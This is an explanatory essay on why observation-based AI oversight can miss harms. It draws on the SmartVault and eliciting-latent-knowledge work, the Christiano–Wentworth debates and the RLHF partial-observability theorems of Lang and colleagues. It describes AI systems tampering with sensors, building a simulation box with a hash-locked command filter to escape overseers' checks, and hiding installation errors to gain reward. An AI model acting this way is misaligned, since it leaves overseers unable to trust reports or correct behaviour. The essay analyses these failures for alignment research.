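# Forever-undetectable harms and the limits of observation-based AI oversight

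## What observation-based oversight can and cannot tell apart

Observation-based oversight means scoring or selecting an AI system's behaviour only by what human evaluators can observe, with or without instruments. Much of today's AI training works this way. A person, or a second model that imitates a person's verdicts, scores an answer, a video or a log, and training then shifts the system toward behaviour that scores higher. But a good outcome and a harmful one can look exactly alike to the evaluators, in which case both get the same score.

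Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about how much the gap matters. In its extreme form, the worry is that a capable system optimizing such a score would cause harms that no one could ever discover, such as replacing a person with a perfect double or leaving a government that still holds votes but has no power to decide anything. One reply is that such harms are extremely hard to bring about, harder than doing the job itself. Some argue in response that faking success is often easier than doing the job. Others argue that a harm can be disastrous even if it stays hidden only until nobody can reverse it.

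### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the example that most later discussion starts from. An owner keeps a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (doors, motors, anything a computer can move or switch). The right combination of actuators can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so the owner leaves that to an AI system.

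The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. A search procedure runs many candidate sequences through the predictor. A human judge rates how good some of the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate those ratings so that the search can cover far more candidates than a person could watch. The vault then carries out the sequence whose predicted video is rated best.

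The judge doesn't have to understand the actions. Some sequences are simple enough to follow, but many are too complicated, and the system is useful largely because it can find plans its owner could not have devised. For the same reason, the owner can't tell what a winning plan really does. It may stop the robber, swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Interfering with the camera is an example of sensor tampering, which means making cameras, logs or other measurements show a good result that did not happen.

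A crude version of this has already occurred. In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and the system learned from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers noticed and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The robot need not have planned a deception, because its training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp to the evaluators.

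The natural response is to give the SmartVault's evaluators a better view, as OpenAI did for the robot, by adding more cameras, cameras that watch other cameras, and a guard who walks over and checks. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it. It may stop working once the SmartVault's plans become sophisticated enough, and they dislike that the owner must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. They consider a human inspector just another sensor. In the worst case that concerns them, the SmartVault, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

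### States, observations and scores

Let s be a state of the world, including where the diamond is, how the camera is wired and who is in the building. Let O(s) be the observation, meaning everything that reaches the evaluators in that state, such as the video, the logs and the inspector's report. The score is R(O(s)), so the state affects the score only through the observation.

In state s₁, the diamond sits on its pedestal. In state s₂, a robber has the diamond, and a screen in front of the camera displays a picture of it. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)), because R receives the same input both times. This holds for every possible R, even a panel of a thousand experts. Under uncertainty, two plans that produce the same probability distribution over observations have the same expected score. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the point statistically,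 saying that no decision rule that uses only observed behaviour can separate two hypotheses that produce the same observations. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that when two ways of behaving leave the same scored record in training, only the learner's inductive bias, its built-in lean toward some solutions over others, determines which one it learns.

Two outcomes are observationally identical when they produce the same observations for the overseers, even if they differ in other ways. Christiano and colleagues list several situations that could be observationally identical to a scene of safe and happy people. The camera might work perfectly but face a moving picture. The figures in front of it might be automata, or actors trained to look happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

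Better sensors replace O with a finer O′. If the old sensors stay in place, O′ distinguishes every pair of states that O did and some that O did not, so it can only help. Any two states that O′ still cannot distinguish get equal scores, and this stops mattering only if O′ distinguishes every harmful state from every good one.

Equal marks can also result from a judge's limited skill. Suppose the evaluators receive the full list of actuator commands along with the video. The two observations now differ, but a judge who can't follow the list still gives both the same mark. This fault lies in R and a more skilful judge could correct it, but no judge can tell two cases apart when their observations are identical.

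### Three kinds of harm

Some harms are visible when evaluators give their score. For example, a customer might open a crate of plates before paying the removal firm and find half the plates broken. Observation-based oversight handles such harms well because they lower the score, which training or bargaining can then use to discourage them.

A late-detected harm is one that people discover only after they have scored the behaviour, or after it can no longer be undone. Suppose a builder leaves the insulation out of a wall and plasters over the cavity. The house passes inspection, the builder gets paid, and the owner finds out from the next winter's heating bill. In the SmartVault version, the robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. In the notation, let s stand for a whole history of the world and O(s) for everything the evaluators observe up to the moment of scoring. The good and bad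 histories then have the same O(s), but later observations differ. How much the delay matters depends on what people can still repair. The owner can insulate the wall in spring, but finding the torn screen does not bring back a diamond that the robber has sold and recut.

A forever-undetectable harm is one that no observation or experiment people could make would reveal, at any time. This definition is very demanding, and everyday examples more often come close to meeting it than actually meet it. For example, the organiser of a village raffle, alone in a back room, draws the ticket of a neighbour he dislikes, puts it back and draws another. He burns the tickets, tells nobody, and dies twenty years later. The neighbour has lost a prize, and nobody can now find out. But the organiser could have confessed while he was alive, so the harm became undetectable only when he died.

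"Forever-undetectable" is a stricter term than "undetectable" as the SmartVault literature uses it. For Christiano and colleagues, a central example of undetectable robbery is a thief who very quickly swaps the diamond for a fake. The vault's camera misses the theft, but a jeweller could test the stone on the pedestal, and the police could find the real diamond in the thief's luggage. By the definitions above, this is a late-detected harm unless something also prevents every later check. The quick swap is easy to imagine, but that doesn't make forever-undetectable harm more plausible.

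Philosophers who hold that only experience matters to well-being would deny that forever-undetectable harms are harms at all, since they think something that never affects a person's experience can't be bad for that person. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, argued against this view by imagining a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, unaware of the tank. Anyone who would refuse to plug in must care about something besides how life feels from the inside. In a passage from 1989, he added that few of us would wish on our children a happy life resting on "deceptions they would never detect", with a secretly unfaithful partner and friends who only pretend to admire their work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another declined to plug in, but about a third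 of the refusers in the first study ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. The intuition is therefore widespread but somewhat weak. The case of a secret double depends less on it. Suppose someone kills a woman in her sleep and leaves in her place a copy so exact that her husband never suspects. He has lost the person he loves. People seem to recognize this kind of loss even with pets: Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* describes a 2.3-million-dollar project to clone a dog named Missy, whose owners accept that the clone will not be Missy. The woman has lost the rest of her life and its pleasures, which even someone who thinks only experience matters can count as a harm.

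### Direct translator and human simulator

To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber puts up a screen, the predictor must represent the screen internally, so it already contains the information the owner lacks. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about the world when people cannot check the answer. If someone solved ELK, the judge could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and mark a plan down whenever the answer was no, without understanding how the theft worked.

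A natural first method is to attach a question-answering component, the reporter, to the predictor and train it on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and people can label what happened with complete confidence. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal record of what happened into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's record and picks the phrase that fits. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted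 video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

In every case that people can check, a person would conclude what actually happened. The two reporters therefore give the same answers throughout the training set and have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They differ only when a person would be fooled. If the diamond is gone and the screen is in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is missing and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training can't use that disagreement to pick between them, because the people who write the labels would be fooled too. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which reproduces them and so fits the data better than a truthful reporter does.

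Cleverer labels catch only some of the reporters that imitate an observer. A trusted operator could stage tampering that fools other people and then label those cases truthfully, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, would also match these labels. It would fail only later, on a trick that exploits something no human understands.

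The human simulator's answer depends only on the observation O(s), which here includes the action list. If the judge also sees that answer, the score still depends only on O(s), so outcomes with identical observations still get the same score. The direct translator's answer depends on the model's internal picture of s, so it can lead the judge to score those outcomes differently. A separate question is what would make such an answer correct if nobody could ever check it, and this question is especially hard for perfect copies.

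### What "exploitable" has to mean

Some sequence of actuator commands would surely put a fake diamond on the pedestal and earn a perfect score from the judge. That is no more alarming by itself than the fact that some sequence of keystrokes would empty a bank's accounts. The danger depends on whether anything leads the optimizer, meaning the training process or the planning search, to that sequence.

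*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that covers part of this. Let J₁ be the total score a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can expect, and J₂ its true value. The pair J₁ and J₂ is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that moving from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers the true value. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its score from 0 to 1 while the true value drops from 2 to 1. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so the score is not hackable, even though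 a robot that cleans only those two rooms gets the same score as one that cleans the whole house.

The definition needs two changes to cover hidden harms. First, Skalse and colleagues ask whether any pair of policies shows the reversal, whatever route optimization takes, so a score can be hackable even if no real optimizer ever finds the bad policy. Second, the definition leaves out effort. Cleaning the kitchen takes time and battery power, so a robot that gets no reward for it will probably skip it, even though skipping it doesn't raise the score. A harm is therefore exploitable when a higher score or an easier path leads the optimizer to it. Ease here means reachability, or how easily training or planning finds and carries out the actions that lead to a given outcome.

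A judge that sees only video can give successful guarding and successful trickery the same score, yet the search may still prefer one of them. Suppose the judge gives 1 to any video that shows the diamond throughout and 0 to any other, and suppose honest guarding works on 95% of nights while the screen trick works on 99%. Either method earns 1 on a night when it works, but the expected scores are 0.95 and 0.99, so the search picks the trick. If the percentages were swapped, it would pick guarding. The choice therefore depends on how hard it is to keep the camera fooled for as long as anyone might look, compared with how hard it is to keep the diamond.

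## The guarded diamond: is a permanently fooled camera hard to reach?

The SmartVault's owner can detect a picture propped in front of the camera by testing the room instead of only watching it, for instance by switching on a lamp or swinging a robot arm past the pedestal, because a still picture would not react. Christiano described a more thorough fake in the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the 2021 post announcing the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) report on eliciting latent knowledge. In his version, a box between the control system and the room simulates the room as a human understands it, including the diamond. Commands meant for the lamp or the arm go to the simulation, and the camera feed shows the simulation's pictures, so when the owner commands the arm to swing, the video shows an arm swinging.

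Christiano was arguing against another commenter's proposal for catching tampering. The proposal was to compare a situation in the AI's model of the world with the situations in the human's model. The distance between two situations would be how much their predicted observations differed under the sequence of actions that made them differ most. If the AI's situation was far from everything in the human's model, that would be a warning. This measure fails for the box because no sequence of actions makes the boxed vault look different from a safe one, so the distance between them is zero.

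The box fools anyone who relies on the vault's own cameras and controls, but an owner who unlocked the door and walked in would still find the pedestal empty. For the theft to be a forever-undetectable harm, something would also have to stop or fool every such visitor permanently. Christiano and the commenter argued mostly about the box, which is the easier part.

### Why a search might never find the box

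The commenter accepted that the distance was zero but doubted that a vault would ever reach the boxed state. Let Q(s) be the score the system can expect from state s onward. Because the score depends only on observations, Q is the same for the boxed vault and the safe one. The vault starts out untampered, with the diamond in place. To reach the boxed state, it has to build a simulator, rewire the camera and intercept every command without error, and it ends with the same score as if it had kept guarding the diamond. The commenter thought such a path was "presumably narrow" and that there would be too little selection pressure to find it.

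An equal score is weak protection by itself, because it doesn't steer the search away from the box or make it turn back if it finds the box first. The argument therefore depends on the path being narrow, which the commenter presumed without estimating how many plans lead to each state.

The commenter also argued that the predictor's expected loss would typically be strictly higher in the boxed state than in the safe one. Suppose a storm is heading for the vault. With working sensors, the predictor gets some warning. Inside the box, the sensors report simulated weather unrelated to the real weather, so a real storm could flood the box and cut the feed without warning. The predictor still has to deal with the simulation's random events, and now it also has to deal with real events that it can't anticipate.

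That is a good reason to think the two states differ, but it protects the diamond less than it might seem to. Training uses prediction loss to improve the predictor, while the search ranks plans by how good the predicted video looks. Leaving the predictor with poorer observations next month does not lower a plan's score. The score drops only if the predictor expects that the illusion may break during the scored period. If a storm has a 2% chance of exposing the box in that period, and exposure scores 0, the box's expected score falls from 1 to 0.98, and honest guarding ranks higher if its expected score is above 0.98. The commenter also suggested that a second AI system could guard and maintain the box, making the chance of exposure negligible.

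Christiano broadly agreed that outside events threaten the illusion. He called tampering that never gives any signal "pretty unrealistic" and expected more realistic forms to be much easier to catch. Neither argued that a permanent illusion was likely, but they disagreed about whether its unlikelihood could be turned into a safeguard.

The commenter thought it could, because a vault would have to pass through stages that an overseer could recognize as dangerous before it reached the boxed state. Suppose the vault is building the second AI system that will guard the box. Until that system starts up and resists changes, altering a few instructions would make it display pictures that fit no room the owner could imagine. An adversary as capable as the vault's own model could point out this short route to nonsense, and overseers could treat the existence of the route as a warning sign. The closer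 the guard is to completion, the fewer steps the sabotage takes. Overseers who judged the whole plan would therefore reject it at the half-built stage, even though the finished state looked perfect.

Christiano doubted that this would work in the worst case. A capable system might be able to tamper in ways people don't understand from many ordinary starting points, so the half-built stage might not stand out. Overseers might find that every state is a few steps from nonsense and learn nothing from it. He also described how the system could commit itself in advance using cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. The system first builds a filter between itself and its actuators that lets through only commands with the right fingerprints, then sends the commands that carry out the tampering. The filter then blocks the few commands that would have led to nonsense and exposed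 the plan. The commenter had guessed that hash-based locks like this never work, since someone could alter the unfinished machine to look for a different fingerprint. Christiano found this argument less convincing when the lock covers the system's own actions.

He still considered the general approach of flagging actions that resemble demonstrable tampering very important in practice. His standard was unusually strict, since Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any consistent world in which it fails, however unlikely. One clean example with a hash filter is enough to reject a method by that standard. Whether a real vault would end up in the box depends on how hard it is to fool the camera permanently compared with the alternatives.

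### When the job gets harder but the fake does not

Christiano expected tampering mainly because the good state could be much harder to reach than the corrupted one. His intuition was that corrupting the sensors stays about equally hard, while real success gets harder as people set more sophisticated tasks.

Suppose people ask an AI system to design and run a fusion power station and score it on the readings in the control room. Raising the station's actual output from ten megawatts to a thousand may take years of extra engineering, but faking a reading of a thousand takes about as much work as faking a reading of ten.

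The commenter conceded the point for tasks like this. The SmartVault had made the problem look easier than it usually is because its task is homeostatic, meaning that it has to keep something as it already is. The commenter agreed that when the goal is far from the starting point, it isn't enough to say that the system has no incentive to tamper and that tampering seems complicated. Christiano then argued that guarding also gets harder as the thieves get better. A vault that can hold off a burglar with a crowbar may not hold off a gang with its own AI systems. He didn't know whether some finite level of effort would defeat every possible attacker, or whether that level would be higher or lower than the difficulty of tampering.

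The tie in score is also fragile. Real guards sometimes lose the diamond, and may lose it often against a good enough thief, whereas a simulation can always show it safe. Christiano had made this point elsewhere in 2021, when he wrote about mismatches between an AI's model of the world and a human's. He noted that corrupted sensors may show a level of security that no one could achieve in reality, so optimizing for apparent security may predictably lead to sensor hacking. The search is then pushed toward faking the camera feed, though how strongly depends on the task. On a quiet night in a good building, honest guarding might work 99.99% of the time, so faking could barely improve the score.

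Whether a system can find an elaborate fake also depends on how it finds its behaviour. The commenter suggested that some predictors might wrongly predict that a sequence of commands will keep the diamond safe when it really corrupts the camera. Christiano replied that planning with such a predictor couldn't produce successful tampering, because the predictor doesn't track the details that make tampering work, which differ from those that make guarding work. A planner can therefore deliberately find only fakes that its predictor models correctly. A system that learns by trial and error can find a fake without modelling how it works, as OpenAI's robot did when it learned to hold its hand in front of the object. But that trick was easy to find by chance, since even a roughly placed hand might fool an evaluator some of the time. A half-built simulation box shows static, so trial and error would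 get no reward for the early steps. The elaborate fake is therefore mostly a danger from planners, or from systems that have learned to plan.

### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a fake takes 100 steps whatever the task, while honest success takes 10 steps per unit of task difficulty d. The two take the same number of steps when 10d = 100, or d = 10. At difficulty 3, honest success takes 30 steps, so a search that tries short plans first will find it well before the fake. At difficulty 25, honest success takes 250 steps, so the search will find the fake first.

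The result depends on Christiano's premise that the fake takes 100 steps however hard the task is. If harder tasks bring more checks for the fake to pass, so that it takes 100 + 5d steps, the crossover moves to d = 20. If it takes 100 + 10d steps, the honest plan takes fewer steps at every difficulty. The premise is most plausible when the fake has to fool a fixed set of sensors until a fixed date. It is much less plausible for a forever-undetectable harm, where the fake must also survive any check people think of later, including checks that use instruments not yet invented.

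Now let the camera show a safe diamond 95% of the time under the honest plan and 100% of the time under the fake. Suppose also that the search subtracts a small penalty λ for every step, to save time and power. The honest plan is then worth 0.95 − 10λd and the fake is worth 1 − 100λ. The fake wins when

d > 10 − 0.005/λ.

With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the crossover falls from 10 to 5. At 0.0005 it falls to zero. With any smaller penalty, or when the search selects on score alone, the fake wins on every task. This calculation overstates the danger on easy tasks because it holds honest success at 95% even when there is little to guard against.

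So far the example assumes that the search considers both plans. The commenter argued that it might never find the fake, which depends on how many action sequences lead to each result. Suppose out of a million candidate plans, 1,000 guard the diamond, one builds the box, and the rest visibly fail. The search draws plans at random and keeps the one with the best predicted video. If guarding and faking score the same and the search breaks ties at random, a successful search ends with the box only once in 1,001 times. Drawing more plans doesn't change this, because the expected ratio of guarding plans to fakes stays the same.

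If the fake scores higher, the search chooses it whenever it is among the plans drawn. A search that draws 1,000 plans finds the box about 0.1% of the time. With a million draws, repeats allowed, the chance is about 63%, and with five million it is above 99%. A narrow path therefore gives lasting protection if the scores are tied, but only until the search gets big enough if the fake scores higher.

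The counts also change with the task. Suppose every step offers two options and only one works. At difficulty d, a random sequence of choices then succeeds honestly with probability 2^(−10d) and produces the fake with probability 2^(−100). Honest plans are 1,024 times as common as fakes at difficulty 9, but 1,024 times rarer at difficulty 11. If a hard task has about a billion (2^30) separate honest solutions and still only one fake, the difficulty at which the two are equally common rises only from 10 to 13, because each added unit of difficulty makes a given honest solution 1,024 times rarer.

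Real planners learn to propose plans like those that worked before, rather than choosing at random. This favours honest plans if honesty took less effort than deception on the earlier, easier tasks. Experiments are needed to find out whether that habit survives as the tasks get harder.

### Wentworth and Christiano on fooling reviewers

Unlike a camera, a human reviewer can ask questions and call in a colleague. Christiano and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued over whether deceiving such a reviewer is easier than doing the task. They were discussing a plan to build an AI system just capable enough to help with alignment research and to have people judge its work.

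Wentworth objected that selecting research because it looks promising to a human reviewer automatically rewards research that fools the reviewer. He argued that even if checking work is easier than producing it, as people often assume, this doesn't help when the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for the measure.

Christiano replied that whether checking is much easier than producing depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognize good ideas that they could not have come up with, even without a formal statement of what they are looking for. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgments, and checking is not much easier than producing. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those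 fields have found robust definitions of the things they study, which alignment doesn't yet have.

They also disagreed about how the length of an evaluation matters. Christiano granted that in a short evaluation, fooling people is obviously easier than writing a good proposal. But he thought that in a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, doing good work rapidly becomes easier than fooling people, though how rapidly would depend on the kind of work.

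Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those really are good. But being good is an additional complicated requirement, and in a space with so many dimensions each such requirement shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Almost every document that looks good should therefore be bad. He thought that giving the evaluator assistance would make little difference to the argument.

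Another participant in the discussion offered illustrative figures. Perhaps 2^200 possible documents would look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those would be correct. A process that picked at random among the promising ones would succeed once in 2^100 tries. It would need 100 bits of selection toward truth, which more selection for appearance would not supply. The same participant expected careful study to reduce the number of persuasive documents, from perhaps 2^300 in a training loop to 2^150 if Christiano thought about a proposal for five years. On those guesses, even five years of thought would leave 2^50 persuasive documents for every correct one.

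Christiano thought the argument proved too much, because it applies equally to human authors and so implies that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work will be persuasive and wrong. He considered that partly true, but thought that imagining delegating the work to sociopathic humans would give better estimates. He also took it as a bad sign that the evaluator's intelligence made no difference to the conclusion. Wentworth replied that the count leaves out an advantage human authors have, which is that they can examine their own thinking and trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They can also show that process to others, and a whole process is harder for a human to fake than a single output. He argued that an AI system's thinking is likely to be very different from ours, so it might find it easier to fake a human-looking train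 of thought than to follow one.

In the end, Christiano summarized the view he rejected as the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

By definition, documents that look good and are good can't outnumber documents that look good. Wentworth's conclusion also needs two empirical premises. The first is that even after the best review people can manage, the documents that look good vastly outnumber those that also are good. The second is that training selects from the persuasive documents with little preference for the true ones. This second premise is doubtful for a system that learned to write from human research. Human authors who are trying to be right already write a small and unusually truthful subset of the possible documents, and a system that imitates them would start by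 writing similar ones. It would be more likely to stop doing so if training then rewarded it heavily for reviewers' approval.

Christiano's argument assumes that more thorough review raises the difficulty of deception faster than the difficulty of good work, that AI systems aren't far better at persuasion than at research, relative to humans, and that the long review happens before anyone acts on the result. These premises are also empirical, and whether they hold may vary within alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical work, which resembles the normal science that people have a good record of judging, from conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* gives an example of how weak that check can be. In 2021, people were confused about whether Christiano or Eliezer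 Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, was right about how quickly AI would take off. Reviewers of AI-written arguments might likewise read reasonable points on both sides and be unable to tell which are correct.

Participants disagreed about whether cryptography shows that judging a solution is easier than finding one. Christiano had no doubt that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. He thought many of the field's past failures involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have looked for something better if AI labour had made the search easy. Another participant replied that people had spent perhaps ten times as much effort learning which attacks a cipher must withstand as they had designing AES, a widely used cipher, and still had no proof that AES was secure. If that learning counts as part of judging a cipher, the advantage of judging over designing shrinks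 or disappears.

The counting argument transfers poorly from documents to the SmartVault. A flawed proposal can look good without anyone arranging it, because mistakes are common and reviewers miss some of them. But the box has to be built, and almost every plan that goes wrong in the vault produces an empty pedestal on camera. The flaws in bad proposals also tend to show up when someone relies on them, so the typical harm on Wentworth's side of the dispute is detected late rather than never. It could still be catastrophic if a proposal's first real use is to control a system that people can't switch off.

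An experiment could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could train AI systems to produce work that reviewers approve of, on problems whose answers the experimenters know but the reviewers don't. They could then compare an hour of review with a week of review assisted by critics. If Christiano is right, the share of approved work that is wrong should fall quickly as review gets longer, and keep falling when the systems train against the longer review. If that training brings the share back up, the result would favour Wentworth.

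## The software installer that hides its errors: what theorems about partial observation show

An AI agent must install two pieces of software on a computer, first the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs run calculations on the card. The computer's owner sees only a log of what the agent's commands print, and trains the agent by repeatedly picking the better of two logs. A failed CUDA installation normally prints an error message, but the agent can hide it by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log ends with the line confirming the drivers, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

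*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people see only part of what happened. RLHF is the common method of training AI systems on people's comparisons. The paper asks which behaviour scores best and leaves aside how easily training finds a given behaviour, which was the main issue in the dispute over the boxed vault.

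### What evaluators see and what they believe

Let s now stand for the whole sequence of states the computer passes through, and G(s) for the sequence's true value to the owner. The true value J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the sequences the policy produces, weighted by how often it produces each one.

If the owner could see s itself, comparisons would be enough to recover G. In the standard model of choice that Lang and colleagues adopt, a person prefers s to s′ with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so enough comparisons determine every difference. Only a constant added to all the values remains unknown, and it doesn't affect which policy is best.

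Partial observation adds an observation kernel and an evaluator's belief to the model. The kernel P_O(o | s) is the probability that a state s produces the observation o. In the installer example each state always produces the same log entry, so the kernel reduces to the function O(s) from the SmartVault. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to each hidden sequence after seeing o. If the log shows nothing after the drivers, an owner might think it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. The belief can be any probability distribution, even one that fits the facts badly.

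The owner rates a log by averaging G over the sequences that might lie behind it. A sequence s therefore has the apparent value

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all sequences s′. The apparent value of a policy, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs over the sequences the policy produces. J measures how good the behaviour is, and J_obs measures how good it looks.

Proposition 4.1 of the paper shows that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, the policies that RLHF treats as optimal are those that maximize J_obs. The algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats a preference between two logs as a preference between the events that produced them and learns G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains on comparisons without a separate reward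 model. They consider their model of the evaluator generous, since real people choose less consistently, and expect results in practice to be at least as bad.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error E⁺ of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the sequences a policy π produces.

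Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy, which for their theorem is a truly best policy π*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate π* and it has a higher J_obs, so it gains by misleading people. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate π* and it has a lower J, so it sacrifices real value to make a good impression. The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student spends the whole hour on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

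Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy π that maximizes J_obs but not J, and a policy π* that maximizes J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, the apparent value minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging gives J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π), and the same equation holds for π*. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

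[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π looks better and π* is better, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. If the first is positive, evaluators overestimate π more than π*, and π looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, they underestimate π less than π*, and π is worse, which is overjustification.

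"Deceptive" here implies nothing about what the system intends. Training could select the policy simply because it produces better-looking logs.

### When hiding the error wins

The paper assigns a value of 1 to installed drivers and another 10 to a working CUDA installation. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 if the log shows the error and 5 + r if the agent hides it, where r ≥ 0 is how much the owner minds the concealment. Once the drivers are in place, CUDA installs successfully with probability p.

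An agent that logs its errors ends up with 11 after a success and −4 after a failure. The owner sees which of these happened, so the apparent and true values agree. An agent that hides its errors also gets 11 after a success, but a failure leaves a silent log. Let p_H be the owner's suspicion, the probability that a log silent after the drivers conceals a failed installation. The silent log then looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding scores better when this exceeds the −4 of a visible failure, which means when

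p_H < 5/(5 + r).

The success rate p drops out because the two policies differ only when the installation fails.

One of the paper's test cases has p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5. The threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so a suspicion of 50% is too low to reach it.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
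| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and the owner overestimates that policy's value by 1.5 on average. Training favours hiding whenever the owner's suspicion is below a threshold. This threshold is lower if the owner cares more about concealment, but it doesn't disappear. With r = 95, a hidden failure lowers the owner's reward by 100, yet training still favours hiding if the owner's suspicion is below 5%.

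The result depends on a mismatch between what the owner believes about the agent and what the agent does. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators know exactly which policy is running and reason perfectly about it, J_obs equals J. An owner who knew that this agent always hides errors would treat a silent log as a certain failure worth −5, and the apparent value of hiding would drop to its true value of 3. Real evaluators rarely know this much. They might become more suspicious after finding a few hidden failures, but they would never find a forever-undetectable harm.

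More suspicion doesn't always help, either. When p is below 1/3, CUDA is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9, stopping has a true value of 1, but its apparent value is −4.4 because its silent log looks like a probable cover-up. Trying CUDA with full logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, and trying it with errors hidden has an apparent value of −2.86, so RLHF selects full logging. The agent then shows overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail only so that the log can prove it hid nothing.

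For any p between 0 and 1/3, RLHF never trains the agent to stop, however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying to install CUDA with error messages hidden always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a better log.

Lang and colleagues also ran a small simulation of the example. They computed a synthetic evaluator's choices, trained a reward model on them and solved for the policy that scored highest under this model. With p fixed at 0.5, they varied the penalty and the suspicion, and the policy switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it included no real people or language models.

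### When a good outcome and a bad one leave the same log

Hiding an error leaves a different log from letting the failure show. A companion example in the paper comes closer to the problem of outcomes that look identical to an observer. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation succeeded but fills the log with output the owner would rather not see.

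A working NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failure subtracts 1, and the unwanted output subtracts r. With a success probability of p = 0.5 and r = 1, the actual average reward is 2 for the default installation, 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for skipping. If the owner thinks a silent log means a quiet success 90% of the time, skipping looks worth 4.5, while the default installation looks worth only 1.75 because it produces a visible error half the time. RLHF then selects the agent that never tries to install NumPy. If the owner's trust in a silent log is only 10%, RLHF selects verbose logging instead. The switch between the two happens at 30% trust.

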